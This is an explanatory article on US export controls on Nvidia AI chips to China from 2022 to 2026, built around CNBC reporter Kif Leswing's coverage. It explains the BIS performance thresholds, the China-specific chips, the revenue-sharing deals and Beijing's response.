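# Kif Leswing's CNBC coverage of US export controls on AI chips to China

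## Who is Kif Leswing, and what were the first controls he covered?

Kif Leswing is a technology reporter for CNBC, the US business news channel and website. He writes about Apple, chipmakers' earnings and Nvidia, the Californian company whose chips most AI developers use to train their models. Since August 2022, his Nvidia coverage has included US export controls, government restrictions on sending goods or technology abroad. The US government has repeatedly changed which Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy, and Nvidia's sales have changed with the rules.

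CNBC hired Leswing to cover Apple and the broader hardware industry, according to a staff announcement reprinted by Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. The hiring probably dates from 2019, because the managing editor joked in the announcement about the Washington Nationals playing without Bryce Harper, who left the baseball team that year. Leswing had spent the previous three years at Business Insider and had started out as an intern at Gizmodo and Gawker Media. He has also written for Fortune, where his author page, *Kif Leswing*, lists mostly consumer technology stories, with an occasional Chinese subject such as Microsoft's custom version of Windows for China. His latest traceable CNBC byline is from December 2025, so he may or may not still work there a year later.

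This account relies on company filings, government rules, other outlets' reporting and independent pages that list or cite CNBC's stories, not on the CNBC articles themselves. These sources are enough to establish dates, headlines and some statements, but not to judge the balance of a whole article. For 2022, one export-control story can be tied to Leswing by name, "Nvidia stock falls after U.S. government restricts chip sales to China", which Google News lists under his byline with the date August 31. Where no independent page names him, this account gives the author as CNBC.

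### GPUs and export licenses

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip originally designed to draw images on a screen. Drawing an image means doing the same small calculation for millions of points at once, so a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units working side by side, while an ordinary processor has a few dozen that are more versatile. Training an AI model requires the same kind of work because it consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip can compute each entry of the result independently.

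A rough calculation shows why developers need so many. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and was trained on about 300 billion fragments of text. Training takes around six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment, or about 3 × 10²³ operations in total. Nvidia's A100, the chip at the center of the 2022 controls, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision usual for such training, so one A100 would need about 32 years. A thousand would need a little under 12 days at full speed, but in practice they take longer, partly because they have to keep exchanging intermediate results. GPT-3 is also too large to fit in the memory of a single A100. A government that wants to limit another country's AI training can therefore restrict the speed of each chip, the rate at which chips exchange data, or both. The 2022 controls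 set thresholds for both.

The first controls were a license requirement, a rule that a company may export a product only with the government's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. How close a license requirement comes to a ban depends on how BIS reviews applications, and in August 2022 nobody outside the government knew how BIS would review them.

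### The August notice and the filings

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export the A100 and its forthcoming successor, the H100, to China, including Hong Kong, or to Russia. The requirement also covered the A100X, a variant of the A100, and Nvidia's DGX systems and any other systems containing those chips. According to Techlife News' *China Demands US Drop Tech Export Curbs After Nvidia Warning* (2022), it extended to any product that performed as well as the A100 or better, so Nvidia could not avoid it by renaming the chip.

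BIS used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to the *Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) from the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler, BIS has legal authority to tell a company that it needs a license for certain exports because of an unacceptable risk that the goods will reach a military user in one of six countries, including China and Russia, but it rarely does so. The letter binds the company that receives it, and BIS does not have to publish it.

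The public learned of the policy from a form 8-K that Nvidia filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on the evening of Wednesday, August 31. Listed companies use this form to report events that could materially affect their business. McGregor (2022) noted in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that the government had made no formal announcement. A Commerce Department spokesperson answered questions from the New York Times only after the news was out.

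Readers learned about the letter from Nvidia's filing, so they had the company's summary and not the letter itself. The summary gave investors the details they needed, including the products, the countries and the amount of money involved. Nvidia said up to $400 million of that quarter's sales was at risk if Chinese customers did not want its alternative products. The company could also apply for licenses, but it had no assurance of getting any.

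Some details became less accurate as the news spread. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022) dated the requirement to the Wednesday of the filing, although the filing it quoted gives August 26. TechNode's *US bans Nvidia and AMD from shipping high-performance GPU chips to China* (2022) called it a ban, and Nellis and Lee (2022), in *U.S. officials order Nvidia to halt sales of top AI chips*, wrote for Reuters that officials had told Nvidia to stop exporting. Leswing's headline used "restricts", which was closer to the legal position. It also led with the share price, as one would expect from a business channel, and a Reuters headline the next day similarly focused on the selloff.

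Those who cite CNBC's August story cite it for Nvidia's statement to the network that it was working with customers in China to meet their orders with alternative products. TechNode, relying on the Chinese business outlet Caixin, also wrote that Nvidia was approaching Chinese clients to discuss solutions, and the condition attached to the $400 million already implied that substitutes existed or soon would. In hindsight, Nvidia's plan to offer alternatives was probably the most useful detail in the first day's news, because it meant the company intended to stay in the Chinese market by selling whatever the license requirement did not cover.

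It had good reason to, since China was the second-largest market for both Nvidia and its rival AMD, at about 26% and 25% of revenue by TechNode's figures. AMD, which had received a similar order, told Reuters that it had to stop shipping its top AI chip, the MI250, to China but could still sell the older MI100, and that it expected no material effect on its business. Securities filings can therefore miss news about security policy, because a company that expects no material loss from a government order has much less reason to report it, however important the order may be as policy. Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022), another law firm's briefing, mentions that BIS also sent letters to makers of chip-manufacturing tools.

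### The exemptions of September 1

In a second filing within a day, Nvidia reported on September 1 that the government had authorized the exports and transfers it needed to continue developing the H100, some of which involved China. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022), Nvidia could also make the exports needed to support US customers of the A100 until March 1, 2023, and fill and ship orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until September 1, 2023.

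These permissions protected Nvidia's own operations and its customers elsewhere. Sales to Chinese customers still needed a license, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) pointed out that the government might grant or deny it. The permissions also suggest that the August letter had restricted more than its drafters intended, since a rule meant to keep chips from China's military had threatened the development of an American product.

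Nvidia's shares recovered briefly before the market opened on September 1, narrowing their loss to about 3.6%, but fell during the day to $132.70, about 12% below the previous close. BNN Bloomberg (2022) called it the biggest intraday decline since March 2020.

### The military rationale and China's objection

The government told Nvidia that the requirement addressed the risk that its chips would be used in, or diverted to, a "military end use" in China or Russia. The Commerce spokesperson linked the action more broadly to human rights abuses and to China's "military-civil fusion" program, a state policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces.

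China objected immediately. The Financial Times reported on September 1 that China had condemned the move, and Techlife News ran a headline about China's demand that Washington drop the curbs.

The dispute is about who was buying the chips. The known customers were commercial. TechNode names Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Nellis and Lee expected the order to hurt Chinese firms' advanced work in fields such as image recognition. Brady Wang, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint whom McGregor quoted from Nikkei Asia, thought Chinese companies might have to buy older chips and would progress more slowly. If the aim was only to keep A100s out of military laboratories, the government could have named the laboratories, as it already did on its Entity List of foreign organizations that need special permission to receive US goods. A requirement covering every buyer in China makes sense only if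 one believes that the government cannot reliably tell military buyers from civilian ones, or that China's general progress in AI is itself a military concern.

### The October rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made both arguments publicly on October 7, 2022, six weeks after its letter to Nvidia. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), announced a general rule and acknowledged the "company-specific restrictions" of recent months on chips for advanced AI. Hogan Lovells describes the new rule as codifying the earlier letters. The rule extended the restrictions from a few companies to every exporter and identified chips by performance thresholds instead of product names.

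The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), lists the military uses that concerned BIS. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for tasks like radar and jamming, and to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The concrete cases in the background section concern supercomputing and military-linked organizations already on the Entity List, four of them involved with supercomputers that officials believed were used for nuclear weapons work. These cases are evidence of demand for computing power in China's weapons programs, but not of A100s sold to internet companies ending up there.

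In explaining the part of the rule on Americans who help Chinese chip factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that military-civil fusion makes it harder to tell which items are for restricted uses, and that this weakens controls that depend on an exporter's knowledge. It also said that one of its aims was to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for uses contrary to US interests. The August notice had mentioned only the danger of diversion.

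The rule settled the question the August filing had left open. BIS would review most license applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would refuse them unless the applicant could show a reason not to. It made an exception for manufacturing equipment going to factories in China owned by companies from the United States and certain other countries, and would judge those applications case by case. The exception did not cover Chinese cloud companies that wanted A100s. From then on, "ban" fairly described the rule's effect, although companies could still legally apply for licenses.

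Nvidia relies on suppliers such as TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its chips, so a chip could in principle go from Taiwan to Shenzhen without entering the United States. BIS therefore included new "foreign direct product" provisions in the rule, which extend US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. The rule took effect in stages, starting with the parts on manufacturing equipment on October 7. The parts on advanced chips took effect on October 21.

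Even then, some of the policy stayed in private letters. In its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to press reports that certain multinationals had received permission to keep operating in China. It confirmed that it had issued such authorizations "in limited circumstance" and advised suppliers to ask the holder for a copy. It also said the rule covered Hong Kong but not Macau, which BIS added in January 2023.

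In its *2023 Annual Report* (2023), NVIDIA told shareholders that it had to move certain operations out of China and Hong Kong, and that the requirements might push Chinese customers toward other suppliers or toward designing their own chips. It was also offering customers in China a substitute that needed no license, the A800, as it had told CNBC it would.

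## How did Nvidia's China-specific chips meet the rules, and what changed in 2023?

The October 2022 rule required a license only for chips that reached both of two limits, one on computing speed and one on the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A800 needed no license because it was an A100 with the same computing speed but a lower data exchange rate. In October 2023, the government dropped that rate from the test.

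### The 2022 test and the A800

The first limit was on computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. BIS later named this measure total processing performance. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when its numbers are half as long, and multiplying by bit length cancels out that difference. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

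The second limit was on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS set it at 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions but not the chip's connection to its working memory. Chips with fast links are especially suited to the large networks that train AI models, as Hetzner (2023) explained in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Restricting only chips that reached both limits probably also spared gaming cards, which are fast at arithmetic but have slow links to one another.

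Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4% above the limit. The 8-bit figure gives the same result (624 × 8). The datasheet also lists doubled figures, which the chip reaches only when at least half the numbers it multiplies are zeros in a set pattern, but these don't count under the rule. The A100's links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit, so BIS seems to have based both limits on this chip.

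Slowing the A100 by 4% would therefore have been enough to exempt it from the rule. The same cut would not have exempted the H100, which performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Reducing the interconnect speed worked for both chips. Product documentation from Lenovo Press lists the A800 with the same 312 trillion operations per second as the A100 but links of up to 400 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version also lists 400.

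Buyers lost little performance. Moving the same data at 400 instead of 600 gigabytes per second takes 50% longer, but if a training run on A100s spent a tenth of its time waiting for data from other chips, the same run on A800s would take only about 5% longer. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, judged performance in actual AI applications to be nearly identical and wrote that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China.

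The H800, the China-specific chip based on the H100, followed in 2023. TechPowerUp, a hardware site, reported that Nvidia had cut the bandwidth of the plug-in card version from 600 to 300 gigabytes per second. That is an early trade report, not an Nvidia specification, but Hetzner also puts both China-specific chips below the 600 limit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) reports that Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations, including weapons simulations, need that precision, while AI training hardly uses it.

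A single A800 did arithmetic as fast as an A100, which is why the government revisited the subject a year later. News reports often described the China-specific chips as slower, and AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* wrongly explained the A800's reduced interconnect as a limit on connections between the transistors inside a chip.

### The October 2023 rule

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a replacement for its 2022 test. It wrote that it had learned that chips not covered by the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new test removed the interconnect limit, so reaching the 4,800 limit on total processing performance was enough on its own to require a license. It also added a second measure, performance density.

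Companies had complained that there were several ways to do the 2022 calculation, so BIS also wrote out the formulas:

- Total processing performance = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, which datasheets count as two operations. The A100 does 156 trillion of them at 16 bits, so its score is still 4,992.
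- Performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area, in square millimeters. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits.

Nvidia lists the A100's die area as 826 square millimeters, so the chip's performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. The A800 has essentially the same die and the same performance density.

BIS added density to block what it called a "workaround", in which a buyer matches a restricted chip by combining a larger number of small ones. If Nvidia had divided the A100's circuits among three smaller chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would stay at 6.04 because its area would shrink in proportion. All three would need a license under the new rule, which covers any data center chip that scores 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. Divided among four chips, the same circuits would score 1,248 each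 and fall below the threshold, but a buyer would then have to link four times as many chips. A designer can also lower the density by spreading the same computing speed over more silicon, which costs more. Adding cheap silicon made with older transistor designs does not help, because BIS counts only the area made with modern ones.

BIS created a middle tier below those limits for chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. To sell a data center chip from this tier to China, a company can notify BIS, which has 25 days to review the sale and may refuse it. With the interconnect limit gone, BIS needed another way to spare consumer products, so it exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers if they score below 4,800. Consumer chips above that score go through the same notification.

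CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips around the interconnect limit that BIS removed. The new test covers many more products, including fast gaming chips and data center chips too weak to train the most advanced models.

### The chips affected and the early start

In a filing the same day, Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 gaming card among the affected chips, along with any system containing them. For China, BIS would again review license applications under a presumption of denial.

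The rule also extended the license requirement to dozens of countries besides China. Nvidia named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among them. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centers abroad. A company headquartered in China now needs a license even for chips it installs outside the country.

The published rule was to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that part of it applied immediately. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported this from a second filing by the company, which was again how the public learned of a government order. The early start covered data center chips scoring 4,800 or more, including the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. Nvidia lost 25 days in which it could have shipped A800s and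 H800s.

Nvidia said in the first filing that, given strong worldwide demand, it did not expect a "near-term meaningful impact" on its results. It said the same about the rule's early start, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. The claim was narrow, because Nvidia's quarter ended on October 29 and the rule as first announced would not have affected that quarter. Hetzner reported that the shares nevertheless closed 4.7% lower on October 17.

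The "no meaningful impact" statement also held up for the following quarter, by Nvidia's own forecast. Fortune (2023) reported on November 21 that China and the other affected markets had brought in about a quarter of Nvidia's data center revenue. Nvidia expected those sales to fall significantly and growth elsewhere to more than make up for it, because demand was strong enough that it could sell the chips to other customers. An earlier Fortune (2023) article, from November 1, relayed a report that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion of chips for 2024. A Nvidia spokesperson responded that the company was allocating its advanced chips to customers in the United States and elsewhere. The statement described Nvidia's total revenue, not how much computing power Chinese customers would lose.

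### CNBC's account and the "loopholes"

The Decoder's *New US rules block Nvidia's AI chips for China* cites an October 2023 CNBC story in which senior US officials said Nvidia could no longer sell the A800 and H800 to China. RCR Wireless (2023) also cites the story for the A800, and Nvidia's filing confirms the restriction for both chips. The outlets that cite the CNBC story do not name its reporter.

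SiliconANGLE's *US places new restrictions on AI chip exports to China* (2023) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson's statement to CNBC that the company complied with all applicable regulations and expected no meaningful near-term effect. The statement was not exclusive to CNBC. When The Decoder asked Nvidia whether the rule would completely prevent sales of the two chips, the spokesperson declined to answer and gave almost the same statement. The officials' briefing was therefore the more valuable part of CNBC's story, at least among the parts other outlets picked up.

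Directly after citing CNBC, The Decoder writes that the rules were meant to close loopholes. The word "loopholes" could have come from the officials, CNBC or The Decoder itself. It was common that week. Hetzner's headline described President Biden as "closing the loophole", and SemiAnalysis used the same term for the two-part test. Fortune went further on November 1, writing that Nvidia had designed the 800 series to circumvent the earlier rules.

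A year earlier, an Nvidia spokesperson had said in a statement to Reuters, reprinted by eeNews Europe, that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. The point about reprogramming matters because the 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher bandwidth. If Nvidia had limited the A800 with software that customers could undo, the chip would still have required a license.

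That phrase favors Nvidia, since officials who worried about buyers unlocking a restricted chip must have expected companies to make restricted chips. The timing also favors Nvidia. The company told Reuters that the A800 had gone into production in its fiscal third quarter, which ended on October 30, 2022, only three weeks after BIS published the rule. Nvidia probably already knew from the August letter roughly where the limits would fall.

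Nvidia was right about the law, and "circumvent" is too strong for a product that stayed below a published threshold. "Loophole" is a fair description of the result, because BIS had said it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for uses contrary to US interests, yet its test allowed chips that trained AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. BIS corrected this mistake by changing the test. In the 2023 rule, BIS uses "workaround" for combining small chips and does not accuse Nvidia of anything.

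According to The Decoder, then-Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted to deny China chips that could enable AI breakthroughs, particularly for military use, and stressed that the restrictions affected only a small part of chip exports to China.

### The H20

In *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, interpreted the new rule as a message to chip companies not to bother designing high-performance chips for China, because "The rules will catch up." Nvidia still designed another, the H20, which uses the same generation of technology as the H100 but performs only about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Since 148 × 16 = 2,368, it falls 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the middle tier begins. Its die measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 2.9, under the 3.2 that would have put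 it in that tier even with performance below 2,400. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without a license or a notification.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | License for China, 2022 rule | License for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

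With the interconnect limit gone, Nvidia could give the H20 faster links than the A100 had. But the new rule limited computing speed much more strictly. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's B300, the best chip on sale in the United States by 2025, with the best chip each set of limits would allow into China. The B300 scored 3.54 times as high as the best chip allowed under the 2022 limits, because the H800 had kept the H100's computing speed. It scored 23.6 times as high as the best chip allowed under the 2023 limits, which BIS kept in its January 2025 rule.

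Neither rule limited how fast a GPU could read its own memory, though Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this speed matters a great deal in AI. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and about 3.35 terabytes per second for the standard H100. Memory speed matters most for inference, or running a trained model, because a language model writes its answer one fragment at a time, and the chip has to read essentially all the model's parameters from memory for each fragment.

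A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, for example, takes up 70 gigabytes. For each fragment, the H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its slow arithmetic hardly matters. It can write about 57 fragments a second for a single user, compared with about 48 for an H100. The H20 loses this advantage when serving many users at once, because a chip can then read the parameters once for all of them but has to do separate arithmetic for each. In this example, the H100 becomes faster at around 45 simultaneous users. The H100 is also much faster at training, where arithmetic usually takes most of the time.

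Chinese companies still found the H20 useful. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) note that Tencent used H20s to power its Hunyuan-Large language model, and they argue that more efficient software has eroded the advantage the controls were supposed to protect. One model can't settle that, since nobody knows what Tencent would have built with H100s, but it shows that a chip BIS had left unrestricted could support a large, modern model. In April 2025, the government imposed a license requirement on the H20 as well.

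## What did the 2025 license requirement cost Nvidia, and how were sales allowed again?

The license requirement on the H20 cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in inventory write-downs and, by the company's figures, about $10.5 billion in sales between April and July 2025. The US government agreed that July to license H20 sales again, then asked for a share of the revenue. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much faster H200. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia sold very little under the new terms until the quarter that ended in October 2026.

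### The April notice and the charge

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The same day, however, NPR reported that the administration was backing off a crackdown on the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. On April 14, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages in a filing on April 15 and said it expected charges of about $5.5 billion. As in 2022 and 2023, the public learned of an export control from the company it applied to. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department confirmed the policy that evening and said it also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

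An inventory charge is a cost a company books when inventory it holds or has committed to buy loses value. Nvidia has to order parts and factory capacity well ahead of sales, so in April it had H20s it could no longer ship to China and was committed to paying for more. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government had allowed no grace period for selling the inventory and that the H20 had no market outside China.

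Nvidia's charge for the quarter was $4.5 billion, less than the $5.5 billion forecast reported in April, because the company was able to reuse some of the materials. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that the charge reduced the share of revenue left after paying for the goods it sold from 71.3% to 61.0%, and earnings per share from 96 cents to 81 cents. That summer, despite what Kress had said in May, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge.

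The license requirement also reduced Nvidia's sales. In the quarter when the notice arrived, Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

Adding the charge to the lost sales would count some of the loss twice. Suppose an H20 costs $5,000 to make and sells for $12,000. Nvidia earns $7,000 if it sells the chip and loses $5,000 if it has to write it off. The difference is $12,000, the price of the lost sale, but adding the $5,000 charge to that price would give $17,000. If Nvidia has not yet paid for the chip, it loses only the $7,000 in profit.

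Nvidia could afford these costs. Its revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, up 69% from a year earlier, and it forecast $45 billion for the next quarter even without the H20. But Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia could not scale back the H20's generation of chips any further to comply with the export controls, and that a Chinese market worth $50 billion was "effectively closed to US industry".

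### The supercomputer argument

The government told Nvidia that the license requirement addressed the risk of H20s ending up in a supercomputer in China. Since 2022, US rules have restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers, even chips that would otherwise be too slow to need a license. The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but Nellis and Freifeld point out that it exchanged data quickly with memory and other chips, which makes it useful in large systems.

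The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published the most detailed version of this argument on the day of Nvidia's filing. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second, or 100 quadrillion at 64 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP put the H20's 32-bit speed at 74 trillion operations a second, so about 2,700 H20s would reach the 32-bit threshold. It estimated that they would take up around 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles between the racks.

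ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.33 million chips at $12,000 each. To stay under the limit, they would have had to divide the chips among almost 500 clusters. Companies rarely split chips this way because large clusters train models more efficiently.

IFP's figure of 74 trillion is open to challenge because it applies to TF32, a format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them with less precision. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, IFP gives 44 trillion, which would raise the limit to about 4,500 chips and cut the number of clusters to just under 300. The conclusion still holds, since nobody is likely to build 300 small clusters either.

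IFP's evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule is weaker. Tencent's published code for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s, but IFP acknowledges that the instructions cover only fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training. IFP calculated that the main training would have taken four to nine months on a permitted number of H20s. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had trained a model of similar size in under two months, so IFP inferred that Tencent had used a larger cluster. But Tencent may have been willing to train more slowly. The rule also applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to believe, that the chips will go into a supercomputer, and most of the $16 billion order had not shipped. Filling the order would probably have broken the rule, but there is less support for saying that the order already had.

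After Nvidia's filing, IFP added an editor's note saying the government had told Nvidia that its H20 exports "violate supercomputer end-use restrictions", but the filing mentioned only a risk. The published version of IFP's paper did not prompt the decision, because the government had sent its notice six days earlier.

### What other outlets took from CNBC

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) cites CNBC for the rationale for the license requirement, that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". Reuters attributed the same reason to Nvidia, so CNBC was reporting the company's disclosure, not an exclusive. The wording closely resembles that of the August 2022 notice, with "supercomputer" in place of "military end use".

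SiliconANGLE also repeats, without credit, CNBC's estimate that the H20 brought in $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. Nvidia did not report H20 revenue for that year, but other figures are consistent with the estimate. IFP cites research that Nvidia made at least a million H20s in 2024, which comes to $12 billion at its price of $12,000. *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025) cites a separate $12 billion estimate from analysts and reports that customers billed in China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year. That share is about $17 billion, enough to cover CNBC's range as well as some sales of gaming cards and other products.

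CNBC's estimate was sound for 2024, but Nvidia stood to lose sales at a higher rate in 2025. The H20s it sold before April 9 and those it could not ship afterward total $7.1 billion for a single quarter, about half of CNBC's figure for all of 2024. Chinese orders had jumped after DeepSeek's cheap models became popular.

The H20 had faster memory than the H100 and equally fast links to other chips, but SiliconANGLE described it as having less bandwidth and slower connections. That error makes it hard to understand why anyone worried about supercomputers.

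### Licenses in return for 15%

On July 14, 2025, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licenses for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the change on CNBC the next day. He described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In April the government had treated the same chip as a risk because it could be used in supercomputers. The chip had not changed since then, but by July the administration was negotiating with China over trade.

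In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. He said he had first asked for 20%.

Lawyers and former officials objected that this arrangement was illegal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the license requirements, forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. The administration could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, but this is a weak argument because a company that cannot sell without a license has little choice. It could also argue that chips shipped from Taiwan to China are not exports from any state. That argument is stronger, but it addresses only the constitutional objection, not the ban on fees. It was also unclear who would sue, since the two companies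 with the most direct claim wanted the licenses.

CNBC reported that the White House replied that the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics. This was probably the most useful detail in CNBC's coverage of the deal, because it amounted to an admission that the president had announced the terms before his officials knew whether they could lawfully impose them. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had granted some licenses but had published no regulation requiring the 15%.

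Little money was ever at stake. VectorShift, which summarizes earnings calls, reports that Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025 and that large orders never came, partly because of geopolitics and partly because of Chinese competition. Fifteen percent of those sales is about $7.5 million. Kress said on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company's total revenue for the quarter was $57 billion.

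### The H200 and the 25% tariff

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25%. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, and Nvidia had not slowed it down for China. Its total processing performance is therefore the same as the H100's.

BIS put the decision into its rules in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below limits on both total processing performance and memory speed.

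| | H20 | H200 | Ceiling for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | about 15,800 | 21,000 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.5 |

The H200 scores 6.7 times as high as the H20. If computing speed were the only constraint, a training run that took 100 days on H20s would take 15 on the same number of H200s. The H200 is only about 20% faster at running a trained model for a single user, where memory speed matters most. It matches the computing speed of the H800, which BIS restricted in October 2023 because it was too capable at training.

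In April 2025, IFP recommended that BIS restrict more chips by using memory speed as a control measure. BIS adopted the measure nine months later, but used it to define which chips it might allow. The supercomputer concern also applies to the H200, since by the strict 32-bit measure, about 3,000 of them in one building reach the limit that officials had worried about with the H20.

Applicants had to meet security conditions, including tests by an independent laboratory in the United States. They also had to show that sales to China would not reduce supply for American customers. BIS capped the computing power they could ship to China at half of what they shipped to US customers.

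The 25% charge took a different legal form from the 15% charge. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, it is a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips can stop in the United States for testing, and the government can tax them on arrival. An import tariff is not a license fee, and the Constitution does not forbid it. A critic could still call it an export tax in disguise, because these chips enter the country only to be sent on to China. But the government's position is much easier to defend than it was in August 2025.

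### Beijing's response

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases before the first H20 licenses took effect. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any "backdoors". In August, the authorities urged companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks on CNBC had insulted Chinese leaders and contributed to the decision. If so, a CNBC interview affected the policy the network was covering, although Beijing already had a strong reason to want Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

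Beijing approved H200 sales in March 2026, but very few chips followed. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who oversees BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, quotes him as saying that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, which suggests that the American side was not the obstacle by then.

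The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

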